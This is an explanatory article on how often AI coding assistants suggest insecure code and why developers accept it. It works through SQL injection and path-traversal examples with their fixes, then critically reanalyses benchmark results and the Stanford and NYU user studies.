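# Developer overconfidence and the acceptance of insecure code suggested by AI

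## How a suggestion from an AI assistant becomes part of a program

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to write code for a developer. The developer describes what a program should do, or just starts typing, and the assistant suggests code. GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, popularized these tools, which now write much of the code at the companies that use them. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Google says that roughly 75% of its new code is generated by AI and then reviewed by engineers.

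Some of the code that AI assistants suggest contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to read, change or disrupt what they should not. A flaw in suggested code does no harm until a developer puts it into a program, so the outcome depends on how often the code is flawed and how often the developer notices. In one early experiment, people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. Overconfidence, the belief that one's code is more secure than it is, may be part of the reason, since a developer who trusts code has little reason to search it for flaws.

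### From request to acceptance

Assistants come in three forms. Completion tools show code ahead of the cursor, from the rest of a line to a whole function, and the developer presses a key to keep it. Chat tools answer in a separate window, from which the developer copies whatever seems useful. Agents carry out a whole task. They open the project's files, change several of them, run the tests and return a finished change. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) argues that agents have shifted the security question from single lines of code to whole applications. An agent can deliver a complete web application whose settings for login, sessions and input checks go into use without anyone having read them. Below, "suggestion" means anything an assistant offers, from one line to a change across many files, and "acceptance" means the developer's decision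 to put it into the program, with or without edits.

A developer building an online shop might ask an AI assistant for a function that finds a customer by email address. The assistant will return working code even if the request does not mention security. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* makes this point with a database query, which can be built safely or unsafely, and a developer who does not specify which leaves the choice to the model.

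The assistant returns a few lines, which the developer may read, skim, or not read at all. In a survey cited by the security consultancy SRLabs, only 48% of respondents said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it. The developer then runs the function and enters an address known to be in the database. If the right customer comes back, the developer usually accepts the suggestion, perhaps after renaming a variable. Later, a colleague may read the change before it joins the shared code, and a scanner and the project's test suite may run over it.

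Each of these steps can catch a flaw, but running the function shows only whether it does what the developer wanted. It takes reading, scanning or a deliberate attack to show whether the function also does something the developer did not want. An agent has often run the tests before the developer first sees the code, so the developer already has evidence that it works.

### A query that works and can be attacked

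Suppose the assistant returned this, in Python:

```python
def find_customer(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The second line builds a command in SQL, the language in which programs address databases, by joining three strings: a fixed beginning, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. For an ordinary visitor the database receives this:

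```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'
```

It returns Ana's record, which is correct. Now an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the same field. The first quotation mark in that input closes the string that the developer's code had opened, and the database treats the rest as part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

One always equals one, so the condition holds for every row and the function returns the whole customer table. Developers call this SQL injection. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran such an attack on code written by the model Mistral Large and extracted every record in their test database, including a made-up credit card number.

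The safe version is no longer:

```python
def find_customer(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

Here the program sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The question mark marks where the input goes, and nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. Given the attacker's input, the database searches for a customer whose email address is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds no match.

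The two functions behave identically for Ana. An address with an apostrophe, such as o'brien@example.com, makes the unsafe query fail with an error, but both functions pass a test suite that has no such address. The unsafe query is a nearly pure example of a silent flaw, which produces no error, failed test or odd output in ordinary use. SQL injection is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of types of software weakness that researchers use to choose which flaws to test for and to compare results.

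A developer who has learned the pattern can spot string-joining in a query at a glance, but other silent flaws take far more work to find. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, describes one from the compiler for Vyper, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. When an array was assigned to itself, the compiler's output stored the array's new length before copying the data. Checks against that length then passed when they should have failed, and a program could write past the array's end. The fix was to copy the data before storing the length. Haynes notes that every functional test in the project still passes if those two lines are swapped back.

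### How researchers grade code as secure

To say how often suggestions are flawed, somebody has to grade them, and the rates that studies report depend heavily on the method.

The cheapest way to test code for security flaws is static analysis, in which a scanner checks code for unsafe patterns without running it. Veracode, a company that sells such scanning, grades models this way. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a benchmark of 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four CWEs (types of software weakness). Each task has a safe and an unsafe solution, and a model passes if Veracode's own scanner does not find the flaw.

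Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for an input that makes a stated condition true. In their typical case, C code reserves memory for n four-byte integers. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product is too large for 32-bit arithmetic and wraps round to 4, so the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion integers and then writes far past the end. The solver finds this value of n, which proves that the overflow can occur. The proof covers only the arithmetic; whether an attacker can supply such an n depends on the surrounding code.

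They compared detection methods on the same 250 AI-written programs. Their own company's tool flagged 64.8%, the solver proved a flaw in 36%, and two common pattern scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%. The gap is so wide partly because the prompts leaned towards memory and integer errors, which pattern scanners are bad at finding. Even so, a rate of flawed code is hard to interpret without knowing how the flaws were detected.

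Attack-style tests take longer to build but are easier to trust. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark made at Carnegie Mellon University from real open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent must add a feature where the project once had a vulnerability. The researchers run the project's ordinary tests to check whether the feature works, then hidden security tests to check for the old flaw. A solution must pass both to count as secure.

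These tests can also be wrong. A hidden test checks for one known flaw, and code that passes may contain another. Some tests require details that nobody could guess, so they fail code that may be safe. Endor Labs, a security company that runs SusVibes on new models, excludes tasks with such tests from its scores (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). It also removes solutions that a model recalled from its training data, which is possible because the fixes have been public for years.

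### Flawed suggestions, caught flaws and the unaided developer

Three quantities are enough for a simple model of what an assistant does to security. Let f be the share of suggestions that are flawed. Let c be the catch rate, the share of flawed suggestions that the developer or a reviewer rejects or repairs. The share of tasks that end with an assistant's flaw in the program is then

f(1 − c).

Let h be the share of the same tasks in which the same developer, working without an assistant, would have left a flaw. The assistant makes the code less secure when f(1 − c) is greater than h, or equivalently when c < 1 − h/f. For the assistant to do no harm, the reviewer's catch rate c must therefore be at least 1 − h/f.

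The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the model behaves.

| Flawed suggestions (f) | Catch rate (c) | Flaws kept, f(1 − c) | Flaws unaided (h) | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | less secure |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | more secure |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | about 0.19 | 0.25 | more secure |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 | less secure |

In the first row, the developer catches a quarter of the flaws and would need to catch 37.5% to break even. In the second row, a better reviewer breaks even with the same model. In the third, the reviewer still misses three-quarters of the flaws but breaks even because the model is better. A trial that found harm with one year's assistant can therefore find no harm with a later one, even if developers have become no more careful, and a finding of no harm does not show that developers checked the code well.

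The fourth row tempers that optimism by assuming that the AI model has improved but the catch rate, c, has dropped. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, argues that we should expect this because as models stop making familiar mistakes, the remaining flaws are the hard ones, and reviewers who no longer see familiar mistakes look less carefully. Vonk does not measure this effect, but the mathematical model allows c to drop as f falls.

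The model also simplifies by counting every caught flaw as repaired, although a developer who rejects a suggestion and writes the function by hand may add a flaw of their own. In the first row, another 2.5% of tasks would go wrong if every catch ended that way. The model also measures the share of functions that are flawed rather than the total, and a developer who produces twice as much code with an assistant can lower that share and still ship more flawed functions.

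### How often models produce flawed code

The best-known figure for f comes from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios, each built around one of the most dangerous CWEs. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. That figure is now out of date, because Copilot was then a completion tool on a model several generations behind today's. Andročec also reports a field study by Fu and colleagues, who found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot had generated in public GitHub projects. Those snippets had already passed whatever checking their developers did, so the figures are closer to f(1 − c) than to f.

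Veracode runs the longest-running current series of security tests of AI-generated code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gave an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% a year earlier, although nearly all the code was free of syntax errors. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the requests contained no security instructions, and the company tested the models without agent tooling or human review. In October, Veracode (2026) reported a higher average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scoring highest at 73%.

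The rise is less certain than it looks. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models being added. Vonk also could not reconcile the new average with the results by type of flaw, which average about 50%. Veracode called 73% a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year before (Veracode, 2025).

The results by type of flaw are more informative than the average because they vary widely. In October models passed 87.4% of the tasks on cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection. They passed 18% of those on cross-site scripting, where a website puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it and so lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. They passed 12.6% of those on log injection, where such text reaches a log file unfiltered. Current models therefore avoid the joined-up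 query in the example above about five times in six. SQL queries have a standard safe form that models can reproduce, whereas avoiding log injection requires following a piece of input through the program to see where it ends up. Vonk notes that the pass rate for log injection has stayed near 12% since the series began.

Ilya Kabanov's study of July 2026 also measures whether the code works, which Veracode's does not. Kabanov's organisation, The Weather Report, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two of Google's Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 tasks from two published benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval, the second of which uses short snippets. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks correctly, but that only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw in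 question. An earlier generation of models had solved 44% to 61%. In one of the tests, the model with the most correct code ranked last for security. Checkmarx gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers. On either reading, more than half of the working answers contained the flaw.

Newer models do better on SusVibes, which Endor Labs has run on successive agents through 2026. The last column of this table, calculated by division, shows the share of working solutions that still had the flaw.

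| Model (agent) | Working | Working and secure | Flawed share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code), March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Claude Code) | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

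The March figure comes from an earlier Endor Labs leaderboard, and the scoring has changed slightly since. The last row needs more care because some results were removed. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* explains that the company excluded 63 solutions because the model had recalled the published fix, which lowers the score for working code and changes the mix of tasks. Endor Labs considers the model equal to Fable 5.1 on security. Even so, the direction since March is clear. When Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent called SWE-Agent, 57% of its solutions worked and 11.8% were secure, so 79.3% of the working ones had the flaw.

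The last column matters most for acceptance. Developers mostly discard code that does not run, so the relevant f for a reviewer is the rate among suggestions that work. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure, and the ordinary test results did not distinguish those 67 from the rest. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 to find them would cost about $7,800, assuming half an hour of reading per change at $100 an hour, compared with $672 for generating the code.

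Results on another benchmark, BaxBench, are similar. In its 392 tasks, a model writes the server side of a web application, and Andročec reports that roughly half of the working programs were open to attack. Blain and Noiseux found flaws in 55.8% of 3,500 outputs from seven models, most of which were older or smaller than the models in the table.

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Veracode, which sells code scanning, ran and graded its own study. Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, initiated and paid for Kabanov's study, though The Weather Report kept control of the design and the conclusions. Endor Labs also sells security tools, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool they used as the grader. The academic benchmarks are no more reassuring, and Endor Labs and Kabanov both relied on SusVibes, so the commercial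 interest is more a reason to check the arithmetic than to dismiss the results.

The choice of tasks matters more, because all of these studies used tasks where security flaws are easy to introduce. Developers also rename variables, format dates and move buttons, and this work often carries no risk of a vulnerability, so the results don't show that half of all AI-written code is open to attack. The figures estimate f only for security-sensitive work, and they should be compared only with a value of h measured on the same kind of task.

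SusVibes takes its tasks from places where a project's human developers left a vulnerability that someone later had to fix. Because the tasks were selected this way, the human developers failed on every one, and their record can't show whether an agent that leaves the flaw in 57% of its working solutions does better or worse than a typical programmer would. The benchmarks have no human participants, so estimating h takes an experiment with a control group that does the tasks without the assistant.

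## The Stanford experiment: less secure code, rated more secure

In the best-known experiment with a control group, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) at Stanford University gave 47 people a series of small programming tasks. Of these, 33 had an AI assistant and the other 14 worked without one, and everyone was asked afterwards how secure their answers were. On most tasks the people with the assistant wrote secure code less often than the control group, but on every task they rated their own code as more secure than the control group rated theirs.

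The result is dated because the assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The details still matter because much of what people say about overconfidence in AI-written code goes back to this one experiment.

### Participants, tasks and results

The researchers recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth at two large US universities and four companies. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students, and seven people were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned about twice as many people to the assisted group as to the control group because they also wanted to watch how people used the tool. Similar proportions of the two groups had taken a security class, ten of the 33 assisted participants and four of the 14 controls. Six of the seven professionals were in the assisted group.

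Each session lasted up to two hours. Participants wrote and ran their code in an editor built for the study, and everyone could search the web, so the control group could consult forums and library documentation. The assisted group also had a panel where they could type a request, adjust the model's settings and copy the output into their program. The researchers told everyone at the start that the problems were security-related, a hint developers rarely get in ordinary work.

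Two of the researchers then read every answer and graded its security, meeting with a third to settle disagreements. The table gives the share of answers they graded fully secure.

| Task | Language | With assistant (33 people) | Control group (14 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory | Python | 12% | 29% |
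| Add a row to an SQL table | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write an integer as text with commas | C | inconclusive | inconclusive |

In slides for a 2023 lecture, Perry and colleagues put both groups at 21% on the C task. That tie means little because some participants left out the commas or just printed the number, which made the problem easier and gave them fewer chances to make a mistake. The model also did poorly with C and often produced JavaScript or Go instead.

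In a sixth task, participants had to display a visitor's text in a browser window. The researchers dropped it from the analysis because the wording was too vague and many participants just opened an alert box. None of those who used the model's help to insert the text into the page itself neutralised it first, so the exclusion does not seem to have been a way to hide good results for the assistant.

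The right-hand column gives an estimate of h, the rate at which people leave flaws when they work alone, and the benchmarks have no such estimate. The rate appears high because, on each task, at least half of the control group failed to give a secure answer, although some of those answers did not run or used a library that the graders could not judge. Even with an assistant that did no harm, most of this group's code would still have been insecure.

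### A path check that passes the obvious tests

The directory task shows most clearly how a flaw got through. Participants had to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the `/safedir` directory. Only this task's wording included a security requirement.

One participant, a graduate student with twelve years of programming and no security class, began by asking the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns the file. The assistant's answer worked. The student then added an instruction not to open files outside `/safedir`, and the assistant returned a function that gives back nothing unless the path starts with that name. The student accepted it. In outline, such a function looks like this:

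```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

A function that only checks whether a path begins with `/safedir` passes the two most obvious tests. It opens `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses to open `/etc/passwd`, where Linux lists its user accounts. But if an attacker requests `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, the function opens the list of accounts, because the path begins with `/safedir` and the two dots tell the operating system to go up one directory.

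A programmer might respond by rejecting any path that contains two dots, but that check doesn't catch symbolic links, which are directory entries that point to files elsewhere. If `/safedir/notes` is a link to `/etc/passwd`, its path appears to stay inside `/safedir`, but Python follows the link out of the directory without raising an error.

The remedy is to find out where the path really leads before comparing it with anything, which programmers call canonicalising it:

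```python
from pathlib import Path

def open_safe(path):
    real = Path(path).resolve()
    if not real.is_relative_to("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(real)
```

Here `resolve` follows every link and works out every pair of dots, so the check applies to the file that Python will actually open.

Perry and colleagues graded an answer as partly secure if it stopped one of the two tricks, and as insecure if it stopped neither. They also used the screen recordings to trace each mistake to its source. For 73% of the assisted participants, the failure to handle links came from the assistant's code, and for another 15% it came from somewhere else. The people who solved the task securely mostly knew about canonicalising already or found it while searching the web. The researchers suspect that people with an assistant searched less. In the lecture, they gave the same explanation for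 the cryptography tasks, where the control group visited the libraries' documentation and the assisted group relied on the assistant. If they are right, the assisted participants wrote less secure code partly because they read less.

The signing task went wrong in a similar way. The signature method, ECDSA, needs a secret number for every signature, and an attacker who can predict that number can calculate the signing key. The assistant often supplied code built on libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant, with 44 years of programming experience, received code with a missing import and used the error message to work out which library it needed. The participant then wrote tests to check that the code produced correct signatures, saw them pass and submitted the answer.

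The participant with the most experience, who had 48 years of it and had taken a security class, submitted flawed encryption code from the assistant. The code used AES in EAX mode, a sound method that produces both the encrypted text and a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering, but it returned only the text. It ran without any sign that the tag was missing. Other assisted participants used trivial ciphers, such as ones that swap each letter for another, significantly more often than the controls did.

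The results of the C task were inconclusive, but according to the lecture, one kind of mistake appeared only in the assisted group. Some of the assistant's code handled negative numbers by multiplying them by −1. This works for every negative 32-bit integer except the lowest, −2,147,483,648, because the highest positive one is 2,147,483,647.

### How secure the participants thought their code was

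After the tasks, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". The assisted group's average was higher on all five tasks. The gap was widest among people whose code was insecure. On the encryption task, assisted participants with insecure answers averaged 3.5, compared with 2.0 for controls with insecure answers. Perry and colleagues found a smaller difference among people with secure answers.

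The control group's average of 2.0 is unreliable because it appears to rest on three people. In the 2022 version of the study, only three controls gave an encryption answer that the researchers graded insecure, compared with 17 assisted participants. The agreement across five tasks is better evidence than the gap on any one task, though the same 47 people did all five, and a few controls who rated their own answers unusually low could pull down the control average on every task.

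The ratings also do not show how overconfident either group was. A formal measure of overconfidence needs confidence and success in the same units, and an average of 3.5 on an agreement scale does not naturally correspond to any share of secure answers. The experiment did find that confidence and security moved in opposite directions.

Some participants explained why they trusted the AI. One, unsure whether an encryption key had to be a prime number, decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Another was weak at JavaScript and assumed the AI knew more. A third trusted the code because it used library functions, although a badly chosen library was the main cause of failure on the signing task.

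### Trust, copying and editing

The assisted participants also rated how much they had trusted the AI to produce secure code. On every task, those with secure answers reported less trust than those with insecure ones. The average rating was 1.3 for secure answers and 3.9 for insecure ones on the directory task, and 1.0 and 3.44 on the signing task.

Some of the ratings behind these large contrasts come from very few people. The 1.0 for signing appears to be a single participant's rating, since 3% of 33 is one person, and the 1.3 for the directory task comes from four people at most.

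A second problem, which more participants would not solve, is that competence could produce both the secure answers and the low trust. A programmer who knows what a symbolic link does will tend to write a secure path check and will also notice that the assistant's check is bad. So the ratings fit the idea that distrust has no effect just as well as the idea that it makes people more careful.

The software logged copying, which is a more direct measure of acceptance. This table shows the percentage of the assistant's outputs that participants copied straight into their program.

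| Task | Without security experience | With security experience |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Directory | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| SQL | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

The copying rates are low because participants often tried again. They made 4.6 requests per task on average, so someone who copied one output per task would have a rate of about 22%. People with security experience copied far less on the encryption and SQL tasks, but about as much as other participants on the remaining tasks. On the signing task, security experience did not make people warier of the assistant's code, perhaps because the risk was in a library that looked like a reasonable choice.

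Perry and colleagues also measured how much each submitted answer differed from the closest output the assistant had given that participant. By this measure, 86% of the secure answers had been significantly edited, while the insecure answers ranged from near-copies to code that barely resembled any output. The researchers took this as a sign that users need to make informed changes to the assistant's output to get secure code.

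That may well be true, but the measure cannot distinguish someone who repaired the assistant's code from someone who ignored it and wrote the function alone, since both answers differ greatly from every output. This model also produced secure code so rarely on these tasks that almost any secure answer had to differ from its output, whereas a secure answer could be an exact copy of a better model's output.

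### What the participants asked for

The researchers sorted every request by type. Most people described the task in plain words or typed the first line of a function for the model to complete. Only 1% of requests mentioned security, and these came from 4.3% of participants. That percentage appears to count all 47 people, including the 14 who had no assistant. If so, it represents two people, or 6% of the 33 who had the assistant. One of them wrote "make this more secure" above a piece of C code.

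Requests of more than 500 characters led to acceptance 42.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% for requests of fewer than 50. Requests that already contained code also tended to lead to acceptance. Many participants used the model's last answer as their next request, and one did so repeatedly with a signing library that the model had introduced. Reusing answers this way often led to acceptance, but much less often to a secure answer. Each round gave the model more of its own code to build on, including any flaws in it.

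The panel also let participants change the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At the default of 0, the model gives much the same answer every time. About half of the assisted group never changed the default. On the encryption task, 70% of the people who kept it wrote insecure code, compared with 20% of those who changed it. For SQL the figures were 47% and 20%. The gap was smaller on the directory task, at 76% and 67%.

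Higher temperatures may have helped participants write more secure code, since more randomness gives a developer more versions to choose from. But Perry and colleagues suggest that people who explore the settings may also be people who are comfortable with tools and persist with a problem. The temperatures weren't assigned at random, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right or whether developers should raise the temperature.

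Within the assisted group, people whose native language was not English did worse at writing correct code on the directory task and, on weak evidence, at writing secure encryption. The control group had no such gap. Perhaps rephrasing a request is harder in a second language, but the researchers made many comparisons in a small group and asked for larger studies before anyone relies on this result.

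### How strong the statistics are

The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points. By a rough calculation, with groups of 33 and 14, the true gap on a single task must be about 40 points for a standard test at the 5% threshold to detect it four times out of five. The gaps in the first four rows of the results table range from 14 to 22 points. The experiment was therefore too small to settle the question for each task separately, and a non-significant result on one task is not evidence that the assistant was harmless there.

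The encryption task gave the strongest published result, with p = 0.018. If the assistant made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 1.8% of the time. But testing five tasks gives five chances of a fluke, and the common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The encryption result does not meet the corrected threshold of 0.01.

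Pooling the tasks makes better use of the data. The published study does this with a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of a secure answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend on having the assistant. The coefficient is −0.63, and the corresponding odds ratio is

e^(−0.63) ≈ 0.53.

The assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The standard error of 0.331 gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.28 to 1.02, which ranges from a cut of nearly three-quarters in the odds to almost no change.

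The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the standard error appears to be calculated as if the 192 answers from 47 people were independent. A participant who understands security is likely to do well on several tasks, so four answers from one person provide less information than four answers from four people. Accounting for this would probably widen the interval and raise the p-value.

The published version gives inconsistent figures for the control group on the SQL task. According to the text, 36% of assisted participants and 7% of controls (one person) wrote code open to SQL injection, with p = 0.041. But the detailed table of SQL answers implies that 21% of controls (three people) did.

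The 2022 version of the study suggests how this happened. Its table did have one control answer open to injection, and 64% of the control answers were secure, the same share as in the lecture slides. In the published table the secure share is 50%, or seven people instead of nine. The researchers seem to have reclassified two control answers as insecure and left the old figure in the text. The published share of correct SQL answers in the control group also agrees with the table.

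A chi-squared test, the standard comparison of two proportions, reproduces the reported p = 0.041 for 12 of 33 against 1 of 14, but with the corrected 3 of 14 the p-value rises to about 0.32. If the table is right, the SQL task on its own gives almost no evidence that the assistant made injection more likely, even though the 2022 version described SQL as one of two tasks with particularly significant results.

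The direction of the results is more persuasive than any of these p-values. Assisted participants did worse on four tasks and about the same on the fifth. In the 2022 version, the assistant's estimated effect was negative on all five tasks after adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming. The assistant most likely made the code less secure, and the best estimate is that it halved the odds. But the 2022 abstract's wording, "significantly less secure", is stronger than the pooled result supports. The abstract of a 2023 workshop version of *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* uses only "less secure".

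### Claims that go beyond the experiment

The study randomly assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how to use it. The random assignment therefore supports conclusions about the effects of access, but not about the effects of different ways of using the assistant. This distinction was lost as early as January 2023, when Stanford's own Electrical Engineering department announced the study under a headline about relying on AI rather than having access to it.

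Other accounts misreported the experiment's design. The Hindu (2022) reported that 47 developers used Codex, but 14 of the 47 had no assistant. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) repeats the mistake. *HiLDe* (2025) describes the experiment as a test of GitHub Copilot. Copilot was then a completion tool, while the Stanford participants had to write a request in a panel and copy the answer into their code. The extra effort might have made them more or less careful than Copilot users, but the experiment cannot show which.

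*HiLDe* also states that related studies confirm the finding, but at least one does not. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) recalls a C programming trial in which students with AI assistance produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's.

A subtler overstatement appears in *Optimizing AI-Assisted Code Generation* (2024), which says that participants without the assistant had a more realistic view of their code's quality. They were less confident and wrote better code, but the published averages don't show that their confidence was accurate. They could have been too modest or still too confident.

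Schneier on Security's *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, from January 2024, has a sweeping title, but the post limits the claim to the programmers and assistants of the time. That limit matters more now that models usually write the safe form of an SQL query and agents can open a library's documentation by themselves. We can't infer from the experiment how often people using a current assistant would write insecure code. Its lasting contribution is the observation that people can write less secure code while believing it is more secure, and newer experiments are needed to test whether that still happens.

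Perry and colleagues warned that students may not represent regular users of these tools, and that professional developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. They added that the position of the assistant's panel and the wait for its answers could have affected participants' behaviour. According to SoS-VO's *Code-Generating AI Can Introduce Security Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, Srivastava, the second author, said the findings are not a complete condemnation of code-generating systems. She considered such systems dependable for low-risk work such as exploratory research code, and noted that the participants lacked the security skills to recognise the flaws.

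Professionals might have recognised more of them, but this experiment could not have found out. Its control group included only one.

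## Trials that found little or no loss of security

Other controlled trials have not reproduced the Stanford result. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 student programmers a task in C and found no sign that the assisted group introduced severe flaws at a higher rate per line than the control group. Trials with newer assistants have also found no significant loss of security. These results limit how much harm an assistant could have done on the tasks tested, but often only loosely.

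### A shopping list in C

The New York University researchers recruited participants from two software courses and a student chat group. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 handed in code, 29 in each of the trial's two groups. Participants had two weeks to write a shopping-list program, working on their own computers in an online editor that the researchers controlled. The program kept its items in a linked list, a chain of records in which each record holds the memory address of the next. Participants wrote eleven functions to add, remove, swap, print and save items.

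The assistant was a completion tool modelled on the early Copilot. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, it suggested a few lines generated by OpenAI's code-cushman-001, the fastest Codex model.

One second-year student submitted a suggestion unchanged. In outline, the function looked like this:

```c
int list_item_to_string(node *head, char *str) {
    sprintf(str, "%d * %s @ $%.2f ea",
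            head->quantity, head->item_name, head->price);
    return EXIT_SUCCESS;
}
```

Here `sprintf` writes a description of the item into memory that another part of the program reserved. A constant at the top of the file sets the maximum length at 100 characters, but the function never checks it, so a long item name overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The related function `snprintf` takes the limit as an argument and stops writing when it reaches it. The student's version passed the basic tests.

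Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the security flaws. About a third of the submissions did not compile in full, so the researchers tested each function separately, using their own working versions of the others.

### Flaws per line and the 10% margin

Participants had finished different amounts of the program, so the researchers calculated weaknesses per line of code. For participant i, the figure is

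Mᵢ = (Σⱼ EᵢⱼVᵢⱼ) / (Σⱼ LᵢⱼVᵢⱼ),

where Eᵢⱼ is the number of weaknesses in function j, Lᵢⱼ is its number of lines, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the function is valid and 0 if not. A valid function was one that compiled or, in a stricter version, one that also passed the basic tests. Someone with two valid functions, one of 20 lines with three weaknesses and one of 30 lines with one, would score 4/50, or 0.08. The researchers averaged these scores over each group. Their main results count only severe weaknesses, those among the 25 most dangerous CWEs.

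An ordinary significance test cannot show that an assistant is harmless. It assumes that the two groups do equally well and checks whether the data contradict this. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that the data may fail to do so simply because the trial was too small. Researchers often forget this. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports on whether treatments were equivalent, and 59 claimed equivalence because a difference was not significant.

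A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new treatment is worse by more than a stated margin, and asks whether the data contradict that. Sandoval and colleagues set the margin at 10%. With μ₁ as the assisted group's true average and μ₀ as the control group's, the assumption to be knocked down was

μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀.

If people without the assistant average 10 severe weaknesses per 100 lines, the test checks whether the data rule out an average above 11 for people with it.

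For functions that compiled, the test gave p = 0.04. If the true rate with the assistant were 10% higher, a result at least this favourable to the assistant would occur 4% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold, the researchers could rule out a larger increase. For functions that also passed the tests, p was 0.06, above the threshold, although Sandoval and colleagues describe both results as significant. The second result matters more because developers mostly keep code that works.

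In that second comparison, the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line than the control group, but the measurement was evidently so imprecise that the test could not exclude a rate 10% higher. The p-value implies a rough 95% confidence interval from about 60% fewer to nearly 20% more.

The trial therefore puts an upper limit on the harm for one task and one model but does not prove that there was none, so the abstract's conclusion that such assistants introduce no new security risks is too strong. Sandoval and colleagues took the 10% margin from medical trials because software security has no agreed figure, and a bank might not accept 10% more severe flaws in its payment system. Looking back at the trial in 2026, Sandoval adds that code no worse than the control group's is not necessarily safe, since both groups wrote many bugs.

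### Flaws per function and where they came from

The result reverses when the flaws are counted per function. The published totals are 451 severe weaknesses in the assisted group's 204 compiling functions (2.21 per function) and 290 in the control group's 139 (2.09 per function). The two measures can disagree because the per-line figure weights every participant equally, while the per-function figure gives more weight to participants who finished more functions.

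These totals do not match the counts for individual functions in the same table, which add up to 443 weaknesses in 226 functions for the assisted group (1.96 each) and 306 in 169 for the controls (1.81 each). By those counts, the assisted rate is 8% higher rather than 6%. Part of the difference between the groups arises because the assisted group finished more of the functions that add, remove and update items, where both groups made the most mistakes. Adjusting for the mix of functions reduces the difference to about 3%.

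On either set of counts, the assisted participants left roughly 50% more severe weaknesses in total because they finished more functions.

Another problem with leaving out functions that did not compile is that it makes the assistant look worse than it is, even when participants are randomly assigned. If the assistant helps a weak programmer get a flawed function to compile, the flaws count against the assisted group. If the same programmer tried without the assistant and the function did not compile, it would not be counted.

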